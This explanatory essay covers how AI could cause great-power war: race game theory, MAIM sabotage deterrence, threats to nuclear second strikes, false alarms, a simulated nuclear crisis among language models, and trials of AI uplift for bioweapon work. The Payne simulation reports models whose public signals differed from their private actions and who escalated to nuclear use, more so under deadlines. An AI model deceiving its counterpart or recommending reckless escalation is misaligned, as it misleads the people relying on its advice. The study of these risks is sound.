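Fearon himself thinks people may be overestimating the military gains. His paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that AGI is unlikely to let a country reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or block every missile fired in return. An attacker could never realistically test such a complicated operation, and the defender could respond with decoys and other ways of delivering its weapons. So even a country with huge economic and conventional military advantages could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

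If Fearon is right, losing the AGI race would still be bad for a great power, but the loser could protect its territory and survival. In the two-period example, the declining state's chance of winning tomorrow would not fall as far on the issues it cares about most. Fearon worries more that AGI would help small groups build weapons of mass destruction or subvert societies on a large scale.

But leaders act on what they believe, as Karl Mueller argues in the same collection. A government might start a war to prevent a disarming strike that was never technically possible. Fearon's argument makes war less likely only to the extent that leaders accept it.

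The contributors also disagree about whether a fast race would be more dangerous than a slow one. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when each country is unsure what the other has. She would prefer a faster, more open race, which would shorten that period and give everyone a shared picture of the risks. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem, because companies and governments in a hurry cut corners on safety and security.

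Fearon's older theory gives both of them some support. Uncertainty about a rival's strength can cause wars, as Kreps says, but so can sudden shifts in power, which a faster race makes more likely. Kreps's proposal is weakest in its reliance on openness, because countries racing for a decisive lead have strong reasons to hide their progress. They could easily end up racing faster without becoming more transparent.

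### Six routes to war

Preventive war is one of several ways AI could lead to fighting. *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, an article by Burdette, Mueller, Mitre and Lily Hoak in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, discusses others as well. According to RAND's summary, AI might give a state military or economic advantages that tempt it into aggression, or that frighten its rivals into a preventive attack. It might make war less deadly and less expensive to fight. Leaders facing economic and social upheaval from AI might try to deflect public anger onto a foreign enemy. Military AI systems might start or escalate a crisis by doing something nobody intended, and AI systems that advise leaders might give wrong or very hawkish advice.

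A state that fears decline could be more willing to start a war if it expects to lose less by fighting. In the two-period example, reducing the cost of war from 0.3 to 0.1 is enough to make war worthwhile, even if neither side's chances of winning change. Replacing soldiers with machines might reduce losses this way in a conventional war. It would not protect cities from nuclear attack, so it should matter most where leaders think they can keep a war limited. The risk that leaders start a war to distract from trouble at home is harder to assess. Leaders have sometimes tried this, but the historical evidence that domestic unrest generally leads to war is mixed, and attacking a nuclear-armed great power for this reason would be reckless.

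The four authors conclude that none of this is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions, human oversight and crisis-management procedures reduce the danger further. These are good reasons to expect peace in a typical year, but they are less reassuring about accidents and bad advice, because AI could cause both by taking over some of the human oversight.

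AI could also contribute to a great-power war indirectly, by escalating one that began over Taiwan for unrelated reasons. Delaney notes that attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem much less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting.

Even a small change in the risk could be important. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* considers someone who knows so little that a tenfold fall in the yearly risk of nuclear war seems as likely as a tenfold rise. Averaged over both possibilities, the risk goes up. If it were 0.5% a year (an invented figure), it would become either 0.05% or 5%, for an average of about 2.5%, five times the original risk.

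### Why countries race even when both would rather not

The danger of preventive war would be smaller if countries developed AGI slowly and carefully. Why don't they simply agree to? Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give an answer from game theory. In their model, each of two countries chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risks. One of them is certain to develop AGI first. The winner gets a benefit $A$ and the other country gets a smaller benefit $B$. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning, but a country that goes slowly against an accelerating rival wins with a lower probability, $x$. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost $c$, which stands for misuse, loss of control over AI and conflict between great powers. (This $c$ has nothing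 to do with the cost of war in the earlier example.)

Accelerating alone raises a country's expected benefit by $(0.5 - x)(A - B)$. The outcome depends on whether this gain is larger than $c$. For example, with the invented numbers $A = 10$, $B = 2$ and $x = 0.25$, the gain is 2. The table gives one country's expected payoff using these numbers.

| This country's pace | Rival slow, $c = 1$ | Rival fast, $c = 1$ | Rival slow, $c = 3$ | Rival fast, $c = 3$ |
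|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 6 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Fast | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

When $c$ is 1, each side does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. Both therefore go fast and get 5 each, although each would get 6 if both went slowly. This is a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement to slow down would fail because each side would gain by breaking it.

When $c$ is 3, a country whose rival goes slowly does better by going slowly too. Mutual caution is now stable, but so is mutual racing, because if the rival is going fast, the shared risk is there anyway and holding back only reduces the chance of winning. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Convincing both governments that the risks are large would make cooperation possible, but each would still need to trust that the other was cooperating.

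Real countries can revise their choices as they go, so Abraham and colleagues also consider a game with many rounds. In each round there is a probability $p$ that AGI does not arrive, and countries then collect some interim return from the AI they already have. Call a country's interim return $C$ if both go slowly and $F$ if it alone accelerates. When countries commit to one pace until AGI arrives, mutual caution is stable if

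$$\frac{1-p}{p}\,\big[(0.5-x)(A-B)-c\big] < C - F$$

With the first set of numbers, the bracket equals 1. If the chance of AGI in each round is 10%, a cautious country's interim return must exceed what it could get by accelerating alone by at least about 0.11. If the chance is 50%, the difference must be at least 1. Cooperation therefore becomes harder as AGI gets closer, which is when it would be most useful. It's also doubtful that caution would bring a higher return in the meantime, given how much companies now earn by releasing more capable systems quickly.

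Each country could develop AI slowly but threaten to speed up permanently if the other ever speeds up. This threat can keep both countries cautious if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and both gain more in the meantime from mutual caution than from mutual racing. It works only if each country can verify whether the other has sped up.

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out a lot. It gives both countries the same payoffs, information and beliefs, and it assumes that somebody will certainly build AGI. The case for racing would be much weaker if the loser could cheaply copy the winner. A more serious limitation for the question of war is that neither country can attack the other. Conflict appears only as part of the shared cost, so the model's explanation of why countries might race doesn't extend to why they might fight.

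*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds sabotage to the game. The United States and China would have the highest economic growth if both cooperated, but in the simplest version each sabotages the other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes existential and systemic risks that build up over time. Abraham and colleagues found that repeated play could help cooperation, so its effect depends on what else the countries can do to each other and what they stand to gain.

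### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (a technology entrepreneur) argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. A state close to superintelligence would endanger its rivals whether or not it kept control of the AI, they argue, so the rivals would try to disable the project. If every government knew this, none would dare to try for a monopoly. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, which meant that neither Cold War superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. They recommend it alongside efforts to keep advanced chips away from dangerous groups and to stay competitive in AI.

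Sabotage could begin with cyberattacks on the computers that train AI systems. Delaney lists further steps: covert damage to data centres, assassinations of researchers, missile strikes, and finally nuclear weapons, including one exploded high above the target country to wreck electronics over a huge area.

Delaney breaks the MAIM argument into three claims and gives his own probability for each, with each later figure assuming that the earlier claims are true. He puts the chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless at about 70%. The chance that it will then respond with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months is about 60%, and so is the chance that the United States will then back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplied together, these give

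$$0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \approx 0.25$$

for the outcome that MAIM's supporters predict. The same figures give $0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 \approx 0.17$ for sabotage after which the United States does not back down. That isn't the probability of war, since the Americans might simply move their work to underground data centres and carry on. But a strategy meant to prevent war looks much less attractive if it has a one-in-six chance of producing such a confrontation. These are all one researcher's guesses, and he offers them as no more than that.

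RAND researchers objected almost immediately in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). One of them, Michael Mazarr, returned to the subject in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that the threat isn't credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also argues that spies couldn't reliably tell when a rival had gone too far, because AI development has no obvious threshold at which to attack. And a country that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could prevent the attack, which gives it a reason to hurry. Mazarr's most serious objection is that both governments would watch each other with near-paranoia while threatening to start a war over ambiguous evidence.

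He also thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards. Nuclear deterrence worked because each side could retaliate after an attack, so neither could gain by striking first. MAIM would instead have each side constantly ready to strike first.

MAIM's defenders have replies to some of these objections. Delaney points out that vague threats can deter too. Russia, for example, doesn't know exactly which incursion would make NATO shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is still more careful than it would otherwise be. A country could also start with cyberattacks and escalate gradually, which would show its rival where the limits were and leave time to negotiate. And AI computing is centralised enough at present to be fairly easy to damage.

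These replies work better for cyberattacks than for bombs. States already hack each other without going to war. They have also bombed technology in other countries. Israel destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 during its conflict with the United States. But none of those targets was in a country with nuclear weapons. Delaney's high-altitude explosion would avoid the need to hit hundreds of targets, but it would use a nuclear weapon, which Mazarr said an effective attack would require.

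### Making a rival's lead survivable

Mazarr's alternative rests on a different forecast. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would offer one country absolute dominance. A preventive strike would then gain little, and governments should prepare for a series of separate dangers, such as AI-assisted terrorism. He recommends that countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, gather better intelligence about foreign AI, keep investing so as not to fall far behind and, above all, make their societies more resilient. His forecast would be wrong if AI systems improving themselves suddenly accelerated progress, but he thinks these measures would still reduce the harm.

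Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose something similar in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. The name recalls nuclear forces built to "ride out" an attack. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that it could avoid disaster whichever country reached AGI first. The strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down.

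The two-period example helps show why this might work. If the United States could defend itself against a rival's new weapons, it would have less to fear from falling behind. If its chance of winning tomorrow rose from 0.1 to 0.3 and the cost of war stayed at 0.05, peace would be worth 1.25 and war 1.15. Dispersing and hardening data centres would also make an attack on American AI less likely to succeed.

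However, they would not make China less afraid of American AGI. Delaney observes that someone who wanted MAIM to work would build data centres in remote places and leave them somewhat vulnerable to hackers, so that a worried rival could sabotage them with little loss of life. Hardening everything removes these milder options and might leave only drastic ones. Rideout would be safer if China adopted it too, or if the United States combined it with the kind of reassurance Mazarr recommends. But China would still find it hard to believe a country that may soon be much stronger, and Mazarr admits that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem.

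### What the United States and China are discussing

The United States and China are at least talking about AI. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced plans on 25 September 2026 for a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange is due by November. China's statement the following day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

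A channel for incidents could stop an accident or a rogue cyberattack from looking like deliberate aggression. But it doesn't let either country check how fast the other is developing AGI, and an agreement to slow down would need such checks. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that these checks are difficult because military and civilian AI are often the same technology, so inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a kind of cartel, whose members would make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for example by using distinct hardware or watermarks that others could verify. This might reassure a country about its rival's weapons. It would be less useful against a civilian system that could speed up AI research, even though such a system might shift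 the balance of power more suddenly than any weapon.

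## Could AI weaken nuclear deterrence or speed up escalation?

A country that built AGI first would still face the threat of its rival's nuclear weapons. AI might remove that threat by helping the country find and destroy the weapons before the rival could launch them. AI might also make nuclear war more likely, without giving anyone an advantage, by rushing or misleading leaders in a crisis.

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, so how much of an arsenal would survive matters more than its size. A few submarines that an enemy can't find would deter it better than a thousand missiles that it could destroy in an hour, because the vulnerable missiles would tempt it to strike first. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Trinkunas and Lin, 2026) defines strategic stability as a situation in which rivals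 deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use during a conflict.

Countries protect their nuclear weapons by putting them in hardened silos, hiding or moving them, and building a lot of them. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that computers were making silos and hiding places less safe, because missiles had become more accurate and sensors better at finding mobile targets. ("Counterforce" means attacking an enemy's weapons instead of its cities.) In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND concluded that AI might undermine deterrence by 2040, and that this might happen even if a country only believed its rival could find its weapons.

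### How much has to survive

Invented numbers show how hard it is to disarm a nuclear power. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers with one warhead each, and an attacker can find and destroy each launcher with probability 0.95, independently of the others. On average five survive, and the chance that none does is

$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$$

Now give the attacker a missile defence that stops each incoming warhead with probability 0.8. A launcher gets a warhead through only if it survives the attack and its warhead then evades the defence, which has a probability of $0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.01$. The chance that nothing gets through is

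$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

Without the first strike, the same defence would be of little use, because 20 of the 100 warheads would get through. Combined with good tracking, the defence raises the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation from under 1% to 37%. Few leaders would accept a 63% chance of losing at least one city. The targeted country could also cut the attacker's chance of escape to about 13% by building another 100 launchers.

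The calculation would be misleading if one discovery could expose many launchers at once. For example, an attacker that broke the code the launchers use to communicate might find all of them. The same error can also recur across launchers, since a single type of decoy might fool the tracking software everywhere.

### Finding launchers and submarines

Mobile launchers are large trucks that carry missiles and move between hiding places. Following all of them at once for long enough to hit them is much harder than finding one in a photograph. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes how AI could help track launchers almost in real time. Drones could watch an area continuously, and software could quickly combine their pictures with other intelligence.

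The 2026 war between the United States and Iran gave some evidence of what this is like in practice. American and Israeli forces used AI to track their own units and possible targets and to divide the targets among thousands of strikes, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. Iran also used AI to track everything from tankers to American helicopters. Iranian crews then tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones overhead could find them. One military analysis called this a "90-second war", but the war lasted for months.

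Months of hunting may be good enough in a conventional war, but a disarming nuclear strike would have to destroy nearly all of the enemy's nuclear weapons before the rest could be launched. It would also be much harder for drones to circle over Russia or China, which have strong air defences. Defenders can use tunnels, jam sensors, and design decoys to fool recognition software.

Submarines are harder to find than trucks. Horowitz discusses placing sensor networks in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to detect them. The US Navy's Task Force Ocean has worked on training AI to outperform people at tracking submarines.

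AI could also speed up the underlying science, though this is more speculative. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040, the field would have advanced as far as it would have in a century at the old pace, and the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines would not yet have made its first deployment. They offer this as an illustration and say that nobody can yet soundly project how much AI will accelerate science.

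Navies can find a submarine by the small disturbance its metal hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. Pruet and colleagues think AI could help scientists discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic detectors more practical at sea, though no breakthrough has been confirmed. The detectors' range would still be limited, because far from the hull the disturbance weakens with the cube of the distance. Detecting a submarine ten times as far away therefore requires about a thousand times the sensitivity, even with no interference from waves or rocks. A navy would also have to build the detectors, spread them over an ocean and protect them from enemy attack.

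### Stopping missiles and blocking orders

As in the example with 100 launchers, missile defence threatens a second strike most when few missiles have survived the first strike. Long-range missiles spend much of their flight in space, where a light decoy balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. AI might help a defender tell them apart by slight differences in temperature or movement, and it could assign interceptors to targets faster than people can.

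But it would not supply the interceptors. The United States has only a few dozen designed to stop intercontinental missiles. Golden Dome, the much larger shield it announced in 2025, would add more, but Russia and China could respond with more warheads and decoys. So Fearon's doubt that even AGI could stop every missile fired in retaliation seems reasonable.

Some ways of evading missile defences create new dangers. In 2018 Vladimir Putin described an underwater drone, now called Poseidon, that would carry a large nuclear weapon. Horowitz writes that it could, in theory, wait near an enemy's coast for years. People dispute whether it exists or how close it is to deployment. Poseidon would avoid missile defences, but nobody would be on board to notice a mistake.

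An attacker might also prevent anyone from ordering a launch, without touching the missiles themselves. Trinkunas and Lin explain that Russian cyberattacks on Estonia, Georgia and Ukraine raised fears about the security of nuclear command systems. They also mention Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and is widely attributed to the United States and Israel. The centrifuges' control systems were not connected to the internet, so isolating a network does not make it completely safe.

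A cyberattack is a poor way to disarm a major nuclear power. AI can help attackers find software flaws faster, but it can also help defenders find and repair them. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) mentions cybersecurity for nuclear command systems as one area where the Pentagon is making progress with AI. An attacker would also have to disable several separate means of communication at once, without ever having tested the whole operation.

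AI could still start a nuclear war by causing panic. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes how a country might mistake a conventional attack on its sensors or command posts for an attempt to weaken its nuclear forces. Cyberattacks carry a similar risk, because the people defending a network may not be able to tell whether an intruder plans to read messages or shut the network down.

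### Why belief in vulnerability is dangerous

Imagine a leader in a crisis who thinks there is a probability $p$ that the rival is about to launch a nuclear attack. If the leader strikes first, retaliation will cost the country $a$. If the rival strikes first, the cost will be $b$. Assuming that waiting costs nothing if no attack comes, striking first looks better when

$$p > \frac{a}{b}$$

When both countries' weapons are safe from attack, retaliation would be about as bad as a first strike. The ratio $a/b$ is then close to 1, and the leader would attack only if almost certain that the rival was about to do so. But if the leader believes that AI can locate most of the rival's weapons, $a$ falls. If it falls to 30% of $b$, a 30% chance that the rival is about to attack is enough. The rival can work this out too, which gives it more reason to expect an attack and to consider striking first.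 The economist Thomas Schelling called this problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack in 1960.

Any of this could happen even if the tracking system didn't work. It is also hard to reassure a country that its weapons are safe, because a rival that could find its submarines would keep the method secret. Pruet and colleagues add that an advance made inside a small data centre might be almost impossible for another country to observe.

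A government that fears a disarming strike has options besides attacking first. It can build more weapons, move them around, or prepare to launch them as soon as it receives warning of an attack. It can also authorize commanders in advance to fire if they lose contact with the capital. These measures all make a disarming strike less likely to succeed, but launching on warning and delegating authority make war by mistake more likely. This is why Horowitz expects countries confident in their second-strike capability to take fewer risks with AI in their nuclear forces. He admits there is little evidence so far, because countries are only beginning to use AI in this way.

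### False alarms and less time to check them

In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. The system did not use machine learning, but an AI system could make the same mistake and be harder to overrule. Developers would have to train it mostly on simulated attacks, since there are hardly any real ones, and an enemy might feed it false data.

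AI could also make false alarms rarer, but that would not necessarily make war less likely. Suppose a warning system detects every real attack, that one occurs on average every 1,000 years, and that the system gives a false alarm once every ten years. When an alarm sounds, the probability that it is real is

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.1} \approx 1\%$$

If AI reduces false alarms to one a century, the probability that an alarm is real rises to only about 9%. But officers who have worked for decades with a system that is almost never wrong may find it hard to believe that an alarm is false. If they become more than ten times as likely to act on a false alarm, the better system will cause more mistaken launches than the old one.

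Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Horowitz thinks it is most dangerous while a technology is new and people expect too much of it. Later, people may instead ignore a system that has become reliable.

Petrov also needed time to think. Governments have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning and decide how to respond, according to AI Frontiers, but hypersonic glide weapons could cut this to less than ten. These weapons use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, so they get closer before anyone detects them. Satellites can still detect the rockets that launch them, so countries relying mainly on ground radar would lose the most time.

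Fast conventional fighting could have a similar effect. If AI lets an army find and hit targets faster than its enemy can react, the enemy's leaders may fear losing the war, or being killed, before they can make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. Extra time helped during the Cuban Missile Crisis, when American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first few days, then rejected them after longer discussion.

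### Advice from AI in a simulated crisis

Leaders short of time might turn to AI for advice. In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) argue that AI will soon contribute directly to decisions about whether to go to war, either by recommending action to leaders or by responding automatically to an attack. They worry that people will mistake a language model's fluent answers for careful judgement. Intelligence agencies already use AI to analyse information, so it may influence these decisions even if no leader asks a chatbot for advice.

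*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gives some evidence of what such systems might recommend. In the study, three language models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

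On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The signal announced what the model intended to do, but the action could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a 30-step "escalation ladder" that ran from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the steps but not the scores Payne assigned to each step.

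Payne also included accidents. Each nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of becoming an action one to three steps higher on the escalation ladder. The model that had the accident was told about it, but its opponent was shown only the result. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games.

At least one side used nuclear signals, such as alerts and demonstrations, in all 21 games. Payne counted tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with smaller weapons for limited military purposes, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one model threatened a strategic attack, a large-scale strike on the enemy's homeland. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. The table shows how often each model reached these levels out of the 14 sides it played, counting both sides when it played itself.

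| Model | Nuclear signals | Tactical use | Strategic threat | All-out war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident. In one game it had chosen a final nuclear warning. In the other it had ordered several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident rule turned them into a full strategic attack.

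The 95% figure for tactical use may be too high. A threat of strategic attack scores 850 on Payne's ladder, above the 450 that marks tactical use, so a model that made such a threat without firing anything would apparently be counted under tactical use.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained, and it lost all four that it played against other models. When the scenario set a deadline, it escalated much further and won six out of eight. Payne suggests that its training to avoid harmful behaviour had made it less likely to escalate, except when it faced certain defeat. He acknowledges that he can't prove this, and the games with deadlines also had different storylines.

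No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. Threats seldom worked. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

These results are weak evidence of how presidents or generals would behave. The side that took the more extreme action each turn gained territory, so GPT-5.2's defeats don't show that restraint fails in real crises. No people played under the same rules for comparison, though Payne cites an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) in which language models were significantly more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Twenty-one games are also too few to measure rare events, and newer models may behave differently.

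The simulation is more useful as a warning about testing AI advisers. Officials who tested GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines might have concluded that it was too cautious to be dangerous, but a real crisis would probably come with a deadline.

### Would governments let AI decide?

After newspapers reported Payne's results, the guest commentary in AI Frontiers argued that studies like his draw attention to the wrong danger, because no government is likely to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Such a system would have to withstand an enemy's attempts to deceive it, and nobody has data from past nuclear wars to train it on. Political leaders would also be very reluctant to give up the most important decision they could make. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the head of the Communist Party, can order a launch.

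The commentary also argues that nuclear forces have less use for AI's speed, because they mostly aim at large targets that planners have chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions. This is only weak evidence, since a government would probably not advertise its most secret project. Scharre and Depp report that in the United States, AI for nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

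Automating a nuclear launch has a partial precedent in Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War for use if an attack killed its leaders. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. Most suggest that if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets to transmit the order. People would still have fired the missiles, but a machine could have authorized them to. A government that thought AI had made its leaders or weapons easy to destroy might want a similar system.

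The commentary identifies arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed as the real dangers. China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700, but leaders who regard second place in AI as total defeat would not tolerate being that far behind in AI. They would also find it harder to judge their position, because AI capabilities can't be counted like ships or missiles. In the 1950s, Americans wrongly believed the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and then in missiles, and similar mistakes about AI would be easier to make.

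Payne would agree with part of this, since he writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The remaining disagreement is about AI advice, which the commentary claims leaders would not follow against their own judgement. That is plausible if they have hours to form a judgement, but a president with six minutes may have little to go on except the output of the warning system and its software.

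Existing rules deal mainly with the final decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any such decision (Ford, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*). Scharre and Depp call China's public agreement a valuable first step. Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year calls for keeping a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions, according to AI Frontiers.

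The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review went further, committing the United States to human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. "Informing" matters because a person can make the final decision and still rely entirely on a mistaken machine. Even this wording does not guarantee that the person will have enough time or independent information to notice the mistake. Other countries would also find it very hard to check how a rival's warning software works.

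Horowitz suggests that governments might also agree on human involvement in early-warning systems. He proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed to prevent dangerous encounters between their navies. Countries would share information about how they deploy such systems, so that a malfunctioning drone would be less likely to look like the start of an attack. AI Frontiers would prioritise limiting hypersonic weapons, because that would give leaders more time to find out whether a warning was real.

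## How much does AI help people make weapons of mass destruction?

AI could help people who have no weapons of mass destruction make them, and it could help governments make more dangerous ones. Researchers use the word "uplift" to mean how much AI increases someone's ability to do harm, beyond what they could do with other tools available to them.

The comparison is important because much of the information a chatbot can provide about dangerous science comes from published work. A model gives almost no uplift by repeating a textbook that the user could have read, but it might give a lot by working out why an experiment keeps failing.

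### Where a weapons project can fail

Making a weapon takes several kinds of work, and AI is much better suited to some of them than to others.

| Stage | What AI could do | What would still be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Find, explain and combine published science | Learning things nobody has published |
| Planning | Put tasks in order and anticipate mistakes | Knowing from experience which plans work |
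| Materials | Help work out what a project needs | Getting supplies and equipment without attracting attention |
| Hands-on skill | Answer questions and suggest why something failed | Practice |
| Production | Help design and monitor the process | Space, equipment and safe working conditions |
| Delivery | Simulate how a weapon would behave | Realistic tests, which are difficult to hide |

A project that fails at any stage produces no weapon, so help with one stage can achieve only so much. Suppose a group has a 50% chance of getting the knowledge right and the same chance for planning, 30% for materials, 10% for hands-on skill, 20% for production and 30% for delivery. These numbers are invented. If the stages are independent, the group's chance of success is

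$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.00045$$

or about 1 in 2,200. An AI that made success certain in the first two stages would improve this to about 1 in 550. If it also raised the chance for hands-on skill from 10% to 30%, the group would succeed about once in 185 attempts, 12 times as often as without AI. Real groups can also try again after a failure, which makes the stages less of a barrier than this suggests.

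Hardly anyone doubts that current models can provide a lot of information about biology. Much of the disagreement is about whether they can enable a beginner to do the laboratory work.

### A trial with 153 beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with a randomised trial. In summer 2025, they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks resembled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used a virus not known to cause disease.

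Participants were randomly assigned to one of two groups. One could use the internet but no AI tools, and the other could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. Participants received goals but no training or instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors didn't know which group had produced each result.

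The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group had somewhat higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%). It also had more people complete each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

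Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. It suggested that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might more than double the chance of success or might reduce it by about a quarter.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect on the main measure. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The observed rate was much lower, and they calculated that at that rate the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

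The trial is even weaker evidence about later models. The models it tested often gave participants the wrong genetic sequences and materials for one of the core tasks, and a model that made fewer of these mistakes might be much more useful. Participants may also have used AI poorly. Four in ten people in the AI group never showed it a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so it isn't clear that more practice with chatbots would have helped.

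In other ways the trial was easier than a real project. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. AI could help more or less with the steps the trial left out than it did with the laboratory tasks. Nobody seems to have published a similar trial with 2026 models.

### What forecasters expected

In a companion survey, subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) predicted that 12% of the trial's participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it. They overestimated how many of these beginners would succeed and, as far as the trial can show, how much AI would help them.

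Another survey suggests that experts have also underestimated how quickly AI is improving. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median specialist put it at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Over ten years, those risks come to about 3% and 14%. Most of the specialists expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but the institute found that a model available in 2025 already had.

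These results are less contradictory than they look. The experts underestimated how soon AI would score well on tests and overestimated how much it would help beginners, which fits the gap Hong and colleagues found between test scores and laboratory work. That gap is a reason to doubt that passing the virology test made an epidemic five times as likely. But the danger may come mainly from trained people, who were not in the trial.

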